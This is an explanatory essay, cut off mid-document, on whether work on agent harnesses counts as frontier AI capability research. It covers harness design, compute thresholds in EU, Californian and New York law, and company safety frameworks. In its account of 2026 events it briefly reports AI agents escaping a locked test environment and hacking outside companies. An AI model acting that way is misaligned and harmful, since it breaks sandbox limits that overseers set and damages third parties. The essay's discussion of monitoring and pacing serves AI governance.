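# Where frontier AI research begins: whether work on harnesses counts as capability research

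## What a harness is and why the boundary matters

An AI agent is a language model combined with ordinary software. By itself, the model can do little more than take in and produce text. The software, which engineers call a harness, gives the model instructions, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, keeps notes and checks results. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a harness for the Claude models, and OpenAI's Codex is a harness for the GPT models.

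A company that wants a better agent can train a better model, or it can keep the model and rewrite the harness. Lawmakers, companies and researchers are now discussing rules for "frontier AI research", the work of making the most capable AI systems more capable, and they disagree about whether the rewriting falls under such rules. (The frontier is simply the most capable systems at a given time, including those that companies have not released.)

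### From weights to a working agent

A model consists of weights, numbers set during training that determine how strongly the units of a neural network act on one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model. They may train it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning), or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). For mathematics and code, the reward can come from an automatic check of the answer. Post-training uses less computing power than pre-training, but it also changes the weights and therefore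 the model.

After that the weights stay fixed and people use the model. In each use, called an inference, software converts the incoming text into a sequence of integers, the model generates more integers, and the software converts those back into text. Because inference doesn't change the weights, the model keeps nothing from one call to the next, and any information it needs about the job so far has to be in the text it receives. Supplying that text is a large part of what a harness does.

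Anthropic's developer documentation illustrates the loop with a small job. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a code file. The harness sends the model this request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a request to run the project's tests. The harness runs them and adds the result, three failures, to the text. On the next pass, the model outputs a request to read auth.ts and the test file, and the harness adds their contents. On the third pass, the model outputs a correction to auth.ts and a request to rerun the tests. The harness makes the edit and reruns the tests, which all pass. The model's fourth output is a message to the user with no tool request, which the harness treats as the end of the job.

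*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that each new prompt in Codex contains the whole previous prompt plus whatever has happened since, and that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single request. A model's context window limits how much text one inference can handle, so the harness replaces older material with a summary when the prompt nears that limit. This can lose details, so Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* recommends putting lasting rules in a separate file instead of relying on the conversation. Claude Code also keeps a file of notes that the model writes as it works, and loads the first part of it at the start of each new session. The agent can therefore seem to remember last week's work even though the model's weights have not changed.

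### What a developer can change while the weights stay fixed

Claude Code has a setting that limits the number of passes. With a limit of two, the job above would end after the same model had received the files but before it could correct anything, so the tests would still fail.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides a harness into eight parts. A developer can change any of them without retraining the model. The examples below apply the paper's list to the auth.ts job.

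| Part of the harness | What it settles | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent divides and orders the work, and when it stops | Have one copy of the model plan the fix and another write it |
| Context and memory | What text the model receives, and what carries over | Shorten the test output before passing it on |
| Tools | Which actions are available | Add a search tool for the whole project |
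| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures | Instruct the model to read the tests before editing |
| Sandboxing | Which files, networks and processes the agent can reach | Cut off internet access |
| Permissions | Which actions need a person's approval | Let tests run freely but ask before each edit |
| Verification and observability | Checks on the result, and records of the run | Refuse to finish until every test passes |
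| Runtime | Checkpoints, retries and time limits | Repeat a command that timed out |

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses, which range from about 100 lines to around a million. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single tool, the command line, while Claude Code has 43 tools.

Developers improve these parts by changing something, running the agent on a set of tasks, and keeping the change if the score goes up. This is harness iteration, and a model can do it too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, ran a fixed model on test tasks, grouped the failed runs by cause, and had the same model propose small edits to its own harness. They kept an edit only if it raised the score on at least one of two sets of tasks and lowered it on neither. They then repeated the cycle with the new harness, and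 the final version was better than the original for every model they tried. Like training, this process involves attempts, scores and adjustments, but it changes instructions and code that a person can read and leaves the model's weights as they were.

Safety testers do closely related work called elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of an existing model through prompts, tools, a better harness or a little extra tuning. They want to know how dangerous the model could be in skilled hands, and a badly built harness would hide that. A tester and a product engineer may well make the same edit for different reasons. Elicitation doesn't fall neatly on one side of the boundary between harness work and model training, since even a little tuning changes the model's weights.

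### Why one word will serve

The vocabulary is new, and people use it loosely. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) traces the word from armour, around 1300, to the straps that tie a draught horse to its cart, and then to software testing, where a test harness runs a program under controlled conditions. Machine-learning researchers adopted it for the software that gives a model benchmark tasks and marks the answers. People still use that older sense, which causes confusion, because an evaluation harness wraps a whole agent to test it, whereas an agent harness wraps a model to make it act.

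Even within the agent sense, definitions differ in breadth. The textbook-style *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agentic large language model (LLM) as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", and Barbaste and colleagues likewise count everything except the model as the harness. De Macedo's definition is stricter, requiring a loop, tools, active management of what the model sees, and at least one control that works even if the model ignores its instructions. A crude wrapper that just feeds the full history back in would not qualify. The definition in *EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is broader and includes the model itself among the harness's components. That usage is awkward for anyone writing rules, because "work on the harness" could then include training a new model.

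Writers also use "scaffold" and "scaffolding" in different ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" for the tools around a model and the code that connects them to it, which most others now call a harness. Some researchers reserve "scaffold" for what developers assemble beforehand, such as instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the program that runs during the task. Gertler and colleagues consider this distinction but drop it because a running agent keeps rebuilding the material that was supposed to be fixed in advance. Barbaste and colleagues suggest instead using "scaffold" for the structural code and "harness" for the finished product that contains it.

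"Harness" can therefore mean all the software around a model that turns it into a working agent, with "scaffold" as a synonym. Distinguishing between the two terms wouldn't affect the dispute, which is about whether work on any of this software counts as frontier research. The boundary between harness and model matters much more, but it is less clear than it appears in the definitions. Gertler and colleagues concede that it is "not always sharp", because companies post-train models with particular harnesses.

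### The call to pace the frontier

Rule-writers now have less reason than in past years to treat AI progress as mostly a matter of training bigger models. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) argues that the next bottleneck lies partly in how well the system around the model handles memory, tools and checking. If that is even half right, a rule that covers only training will miss much of the progress it is meant to slow, but a rule that covers every improvement to an agent could apply to a lot of everyday software work.

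The question became pressing in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts that on 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

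A week later employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures on 2 August. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

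The letter's signatories did not request an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the many signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" but do want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories also did not define what they would pace. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls the term vague and asks which research activities it should cover. IFP suggests identifying the kinds of automated AI research that carry severe risks and, past some threshold, moving computing power and staff from those to serving users and building new applications. A better coding harness is hard to classify under that scheme because it is both a new application and a tool that an AI company uses to automate its research.

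### Rules that depend on the definition

About a week after the letter, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published more concrete proposals in *How to pace the US frontier*. One option is to divide up each company's computing power, such as at least 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research with published results. That leaves 5% for capability research, the work of making AI systems able to do more. Suppose a company tests a new harness with ten thousand trial runs. These runs don't serve outside customers, so they are not part of the 70%. If they count as capability research, they have to fit into the 5%, and if they count as product development, it is unclear where they go, because the proposal names no share for that.

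Other rules limit who may use a model, and for what. In the same proposals, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. Auditors would decide whether a model's activity amounted to conducting or assisting research, which the AI Futures Project thinks is feasible "with some iteration". Anthropic's engineers could then use their newest model to improve Claude Code only if harness work did not count as research. The US government had already restricted access to some models that summer, but in the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Nolan reports, officials acted on what the model could do, whereas a rule about research has to be based on what the user is doing with it.

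Usage data raises the same problem. The AI Futures Project wants companies to agree not to train on customers' data or on logs from outside use, since they could otherwise collect training material by serving customers. Agents produce unusually detailed logs. Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result to a file on the user's machine. An engineer who obtained this file could find the step where the agent went wrong and fix the harness. The customer's work would then have improved the next version of the agent without any training. A ban on training would allow this, but a ban on using the data for capability research might not. The issue hardly arises for customers with zero data retention, because the provider does not store their prompts and outputs.

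There are three main answers to where frontier research begins. The narrowest includes only changes to the model, so it excludes harness work however much it helps. The broadest includes anything that improves the whole system's capabilities, whether the gain comes from the weights or the code around them. The third depends on how much computing power the work uses and whether its results go to customers or into the company's own research and its next model.

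## The view that only changes to the model count

The narrowest answer counts only changes to the weights, and its appeal is mostly practical. A regulator can identify a set of weights, ask when they last changed and estimate how much computing power went into them. A harness is harder to track because a developer can change it by editing a file of instructions.

### A countable input

Lawmakers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate the total. The first multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The second multiplies the number of parameters (roughly, weights) by the number of training tokens (short pieces of text), and then by about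 six. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, the second method gives about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%.

California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need a little over three weeks to reach that total, based on the Commission's figures for the chip. A developer has to set aside the chips beforehand, so no one crosses the threshold by accident. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a survey of the drafting problem, lists this as an advantage because a developer can predict before training whether a rule will apply, and an official can check afterwards.

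Harness work looks quite different. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) is a guide for working programmers who want to supervise coding agents less closely, and it teaches them how to gain confidence in code that a model wrote. When programmers at an online shop make their agent run the tests before it finishes, they have improved a harness. If that counted as frontier AI research, a rule aimed at a handful of companies would also cover firms that have never trained a model and never will.

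The claim that only weights are definite goes a little too far. A United Nations University report, *Engineering and governing agent harness*, treats the harness as a definite thing that organisations can document, test, buy and regulate. That seems right, since a harness is code and an inspector can archive two versions and compare them. But there is no unit for measuring the difference between them. Counting the changed lines won't show their effect, since ten lines may do nothing or may let the agent finish jobs it used to abandon.

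### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (broadly trained, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model.

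The statute doesn't explicitly exclude a new harness from "other material modifications", but the phrase follows two kinds of training and concerns changes to a foundation model, so the natural reading leaves the harness out. The rest of the law fits that reading. It defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training". Large developers (those with revenue above $500 million a year) must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering, but they have no matching duty for harness code.

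An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used much wider language. It had a category called "post-training modification", which, according to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, meant changing a model's capabilities by any means, including giving it tools or "combining the model with, or integrating it into, other software". A new harness would plainly have qualified, but the law California eventually enacted does not include this definition.

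New York's RAISE Act is now close to SB 53. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also covered any model derived from one of these by knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment removed the cost test and the distillation clause but kept the computing threshold. The amended act therefore covers less than "any change to the weights", because a small distilled model can be very capable and still fall well below 10²⁶ operations.

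Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads New York's amended act as excluding any company that merely uses or hosts other developers' models, or builds applications on them. The act therefore clearly does not cover a start-up that builds a harness on somebody else's model. California's law gives the same result, because its definition of a frontier developer depends on having trained a model.

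Anthropic's case is less clear, because it trained Claude and is already a frontier developer. Suppose it releases a much better Claude Code without changing the model's weights. California and New York both require a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Both also let large developers explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' framework requirements as identical. A better harness therefore doesn't require a new report by default, though a company could write its framework so that it did.

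The harness can still affect what a company has to report. Large developers in both states must send a state office regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A harness that lets a model run experiments overnight unsupervised ought to change such an assessment. This would change the contents of a filing the company already has to make, but it would not make harness work a regulated activity.

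Neither state gives companies a general exemption for research. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, along with Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium. California has no academic exemption, but its definition of deployment excludes giving a model to outside parties mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds. As a working test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models and that it therefore carries "systemic risk", which its provider must assess and reduce. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities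 or impact are equivalent. It has been able to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August 2026.

The European Commission treats an outside company that alters someone else's model as the legal provider of the altered model if the alteration took more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. If the company can't determine or estimate that figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model. The Commission says few modifications are likely to be that large at present, and its *General FAQ* describes the cases as exceptional. Building a new harness involves no training, so the builder does not take on the duties of a model's provider, though it may become the provider of an AI *system*, for which the Act has separate rules.

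The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes everything the same company does to the model afterwards. A new harness from that company therefore does not create a second model or require a new notification. However, the provider of a systemic-risk model has to keep assessing its risks for as long as the model is on the market, and the EU's Code of Practice sets out how. The guidelines also advise a provider who wants to argue that its model is not among the most advanced to submit information about "expected tool use", so the harness is part of the evidence of what the model can do.

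The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Companies can also leave some research out of the training total, including computing that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". If a company tests a new harness with ten thousand trial runs, and engineers read the results and rewrite the harness, none of that computing seems to count towards the model's total. If the company later trains the model on the transcripts, the runs look like synthetic training data. The Commission counts all the computing that generated such data, even for samples the company threw away, unless the data is publicly accessible. The company may start the runs before deciding which it will do.

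These statutes are precedents for the narrow view, but weaker ones than they appear. They determine who must publish, assess and report. None of them limits research, and where they mention it, it is usually to reduce those obligations. The pacing proposals of 2026 would restrict research itself, so a drafter who borrowed SB 53's threshold would be using it for a purpose it wasn't written for. California's SB 27, which has its own definition of frontier AI research, is more relevant.

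### Harness building as responsible deployment

Another argument for leaving harnesses out is that public authorities want companies to build them. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), an article on harness engineering published on 2 September, summarises what the Bank heard in an information-sharing forum about using advanced models for cyber defence. Its main point is that, to turn access to a powerful model into a working defence, a firm has to decide what code to give the model, how to check its findings and which engineer should receive them.

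Much of the article is about how firms can use the harness and its surroundings to impose restraints. They can isolate the network, limit who may use the model, require approval before an action and keep the agent away from live systems. Firms also described having several specialised agents compare their findings before a person sees them, which reduces false alarms. All of this is harness iteration. If a cap on frontier research covered it, a bank's work to tighten its agent's permissions would count towards the cap.

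The article sets no supervisory expectations, and the Bank calls it a summary of discussions. Other authorities have been more direct. The Australian Signals Directorate, for example, urges organisations to adopt these tools at least as quickly as attackers do, but warns that a harness that can find and patch flaws can also exploit them.

The Bank is an awkward source to cite here, since it cares about harnesses because the benefit a firm gets "may depend as much on harness design as on the underlying model itself". The FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, reports in *Frontier AI cyber resilience* that firms testing these models went further and said the surrounding tools, controls and oversight mattered more than the choice of model. In *Why an AI Harness May Matter More Than the Latest Model* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that restricting access to the leading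 models won't contain their hacking abilities, because a harness can coordinate several models and send work to cheap local ones. A bank hardening its own systems is still doing something very different from an AI company building a better research agent. The evidence supports an exemption for the bank, but it doesn't show that harness work in general adds little.

### Christiano's case for openness

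In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought safety testers would reduce risk by publishing more of what they learned about language-model agents, including small improvements in agent design that were hard to separate from the test results. His argument, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model*, gave a reason to be relaxed about harness work even if it was not trivial. ARC Evals, a testing group he had helped to start, was withholding some of this information. Its account of testing GPT-4 and Claude left out the transcripts and the details of the agents. In *Managing risks of our own work*, ARC Evals also leaned towards the view that fuller publication would reduce risk, but with less confidence.

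Part of his reasoning was that these agents broke a job into steps that a person could read and understand. To reach a given level of ability, he preferred a weaker model with more structure around it to a stronger model trained end to end, because people can inspect the structure and step in. He also worried about what he called an overhang. If companies spent billions on models and only millions on agents, easy improvements to agents would pile up until somebody made them all in a rush. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day through better agents now would slow it by half a day later, when the time would be worth more. Separately, publishing test results would make governments and AI companies less likely to underestimate what models could do.

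He was not recommending harness work as a safety strategy. He said he was ambivalent about the net effect of better agents, and he discouraged people from deliberately speeding up their development.

Oliver Habryka objected in the replies that agents wouldn't stay legible. He expected developers to train them end to end with reinforcement learning in complicated environments, and thought the resulting agents would be hard to audit. Christiano answered that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to performance, and that the gap between a model's immediate answers and its performance with tools would keep growing.

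Habryka's view of training has held up better. In a 2025 article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, the research group Epoch AI estimated that computing power for reasoning training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, had been growing about tenfold every three to five months. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during such training. Christiano was right that tools would matter more, as products like Claude Code show. The secrecy has also faded enough that Barbaste and colleagues could compare the source code of eleven harnesses.

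The legibility argument now covers less than it did. It still applies to a checklist or permission rule that a person can read, but much less to an agent whose skill at using the harness comes from reinforcement learning. Christiano never expected the harness and the model to stay separate. He wrote in the same exchange that the obvious approach was to improve performance by breaking tasks down and "then to distill the result back into the model". On that plan, a rule that exempts harness work exempts the first half of a training method.

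### Training compute as a weakening proxy

The main objection to the narrow view is that regulators can infer less and less about a deployed system's capabilities from its training compute. Epoch AI writes that when the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, and more of it fairly reliably produced a more capable model. Later methods get more from each operation. OpenAI's o1 probably began as GPT-4o, received additional training that likely used less than a tenth of the original compute, and reasoned for longer before answering. Its score rose from 48% to 77% on a set of hard science questions and from 50% to 95% on difficult competition mathematics. Epoch AI thinks spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed very little.

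The total leaves out some of the relevant computing. A distilled model gets ability from a larger one, whose training is usually not counted. Reinforcement learning often depends on a reward model, a separate model that grades the answers and can take a lot of computing to train. The Commission's guidelines let companies leave out the training of both the larger model and the reward model.

A legislature could fix much of this without giving up the narrow view. It could add the missing categories or give some kinds of training more weight, though Epoch AI doubts that anyone yet understands how the different kinds interact well enough to do this properly. These fixes only address how the weights were produced, whereas a harness changes what the system can do without changing the weights. Epoch AI's examples are Claude Code, which makes Claude far better at programming by connecting it to tools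 and databases, and OpenAI's o3, which scores much higher with tools than without them. Counting training compute differently would not capture these gains. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, likewise argues that rules written for models will not cover agentic systems such as Codex, Claude Cowork and OpenClaw.

Defenders of the threshold can concede nearly all of this. Sexton still calls training compute "a workable proxy", and the Commission uses it while calling it an imperfect one. Epoch AI's own article credits it with being "roughly allocated before training begins, auditable after, and comparable across organizations", and adds that the most capable models will probably continue to come from the largest training budgets. On this view, the threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and capability tests can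 then assess them. A more accurate definition, such as "any work that makes the deployed system more capable", would be useless if nobody outside the company could apply it. California's SB 53 includes a similar preference, requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, aiming for ones that are simple to apply and that parties other than the developer can verify.

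This reply seems good enough for a transparency law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are over the threshold regardless of their harnesses, so if the law misses a harness improvement, the public loses one report at most. The reply is less convincing for a cap on research. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that a measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to aim at it. A transparency law gives companies only a modest reason to do so. A cap that counted only training would give them a stronger one, because it would not limit the engineers and chips they moved to harness work.

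## The view that capability belongs to the whole system

Nobody uses a set of weights by itself. A customer who wants working code, or an attacker who wants to break into a network, uses a model with a harness, and the result depends on both. On the whole-system view, anyone who improves their combined performance is doing capability research, whether they retrain the model or rewrite the software around it.

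In the auth.ts job, Claude Code fails with a limit of two passes and succeeds with a limit of four, using the same weights. If capability means what the agent can get done, then changing that number in a settings file raised the agent's capability.

One reply is that the model could fix the tests all along and the setting got in the way. On this view, capability is the best a model can do in any harness, so harness work reveals capability without adding to it. Safety testers often talk this way when they discuss elicitation. The position is coherent, but it doesn't help much with assessing risk, because nobody knows what the best possible harness for a model would be. The danger from a model rises when somebody finds a better harness, whether they created an ability or uncovered it.

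### Thresholds for AI that does AI research

Company safety frameworks, which describe the dangers companies test for and the precautions they will take, already adopt part of the whole-system view. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the testing group METR (formerly ARC Evals), compares twelve frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger precautions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that can do AI research.

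Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, sets a threshold that can be crossed in two ways. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. The second is for AI progress to accelerate dramatically, probably because AI is automating the research. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as overall AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

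Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The July revision added that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

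OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either a superhuman research agent or a jump between model generations, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI requires stronger security at High, and at Critical it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

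Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) also has two relevant thresholds. A model reaches the acceleration threshold when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the automation threshold when it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

These definitions are hard to apply. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum critique, points out that OpenAI's Critical level could let about three years of progress pass before it took effect, since seven months at five times the 2024 pace equals nearly three years at that pace. Its author prefers Anthropic's factor of two, though the companies measure from different baselines. The critique proposes a halt once a model can complete, half the time, tasks that take a person two months, as measured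 by an independent body. That would be easier to check, but testers must put the model in some harness to measure how long a task an agent can handle, so the choice of harness would affect when the halt began.

Anthropic has already dropped from its policy a lower threshold that it found hard to apply, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later the company rewrote the policy, and the current version does not include the threshold.

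### Testing with a good harness, and testing again

A threshold gives little protection if testers use a weak harness or never retest after the harness improves. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, addresses both problems. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities providers should consider when looking for systemic risks, but it sets no threshold. According to the extracts in METR, signatories must define their own measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached.

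| Document | Harness for testing | What can lead to a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No stated standard | A regular report every three to six months; release of a significantly more capable model; discovery that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
| OpenAI, version 2 | The "best presently-available scaffolds" | An agent that substantially advances the frontier; significant new features; an update with unexpectedly large gains |
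| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Suitable scaffolding and other aids | A later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
| EU Code of Practice | State-of-the-art elicitation, with scaffolding and tools equivalent to those in expected use | A material change in capabilities or use, including access to new tools; usually every six months for a company's most capable models |

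OpenAI's framework comes closest to the whole-system view. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address, and its examples include significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally. A much better version of Codex could therefore require new tests even if it ran on an old model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides the unclear cases. The commitment is weaker if an outsider builds the better harness. OpenAI says it will monitor changes in elicitation techniques and reassess its tests "as needed", but it sets no deadline.

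Anthropic once had a more definite rule. From October 2024, its policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", a phrase broad enough to cover harness work. Under the original 2023 policy, the interval was three months, and testers should spend 1% of compute on elicitation. The 2024 version instead required testers to match the effort of likely adversaries. The current version has neither of these elicitation requirements.

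Anthropic reports every three to six months, at least as often as the old six-month rule required, and a much better research harness in August ought to affect the next report. But the policy no longer treats improvements around the model as a reason to test, and it doesn't require testers to use the company's best harness. Even under the older rules, some tests lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic admitted this in 2024, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model was low.

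Anthropic also dropped a larger promise in the 2026 rewrite. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic now commits to delays only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model.

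After its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI paused runs of frontier models in its research clusters if the runs could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that from 7 August the company required monitoring whenever its Astra model ran with tools, and that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*. In late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on a framework for its new training practices. The pause and the monitoring rule both depended on what the software let the model do, which fits the whole-system view.

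OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applies the same thinking to a capability threshold. It announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that "with the right tools and access" the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Although OpenAI assigns this level to the model, the level describes what the model can do in a suitable harness.

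OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to meet the EU Code and California's SB 53, treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may later do. It also commits OpenAI to record the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a risk would fail. A better harness is an obvious candidate for such a condition. Still, the term "lower bound" suggests that the ability was already in the model. The frameworks treat harnesses as an important way to find out what a model can do, but this falls short of saying that the people who build them are doing capability research.

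### A model's ability and a person's work

Capability thresholds concern what a model can do, whereas a cap on research concerns what people and their agents are doing, so a model's capability doesn't determine whether work counts as AI research. A researcher who invents a training method with pen and paper is doing AI research even if no model could have helped. And a model that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff isn't doing AI research while it answers a customer's question about a delivery.

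Harness work makes the two questions easy to confuse. Suppose an engineer builds a harness in which Claude can run training experiments all night, and testers then find that Claude crosses the threshold for automated research. Someone who holds the whole-system view will say the engineer was doing capability research, because the harness got Claude across the threshold. Someone who counts only changes to the weights can accept the test result and still disagree. The frameworks don't settle this disagreement, so they are weaker precedents for the whole-system view than their testing rules make them appear.

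Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to cover any internal model that the company is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Anthropic also plans to keep logs of "all critical AI-development activities" and have AI check them for problems. The policy defines neither phrase, so if an agent spends a week rewriting Claude Code, someone at Anthropic has to decide whether that is research, critical AI development, or just software maintenance.

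### Measuring a harness in units of training

A rule based on effects needs some way to compare a better harness with a better-trained model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed one in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They called it compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement:

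compute-equivalent gain = C* ÷ C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C* is the compute that would be needed to train a model to reach the improved score without the enhancement.

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 40% on a programming test in a basic harness, and every tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points. A new harness raises the score to 52%, a gain of 12 points, which is 12 ÷ 15 = 0.8 of a tenfold step. Since 10^0.8 is about 6.3, C* is about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the compute-equivalent gain is about 6.3.

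Davidson and colleagues used published results to estimate gains instead of running new experiments. Most of the enhancements they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. These figures are mainly of historical interest, since they describe models from 2023 and earlier. They also don't isolate the effect of harness work, because some of the enhancements involved fine-tuning, typically for less than 1% of the original training cost.

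The measure is useful for comparing improvements, but it would make an unreliable legal threshold. If each tenfold increase in compute added only 5 points to the test in the example, the same harness, with the same 12-point improvement, would have a gain of about 250. Sometimes C* also doesn't exist. No amount of training compute lets a model run the tests in auth.ts if it has no tool for running programs.

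Compute-equivalent gain also exposes an ambiguity in Anthropic's threshold. In the company's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. If harness improvements in one year were worth an extra ninefold increase in compute, they would double the rate of progress on their own. The policy is unclear on whether such gains count toward "AI aggregate capabilities", and nobody can say how close the threshold is without deciding that.

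### The capability stack

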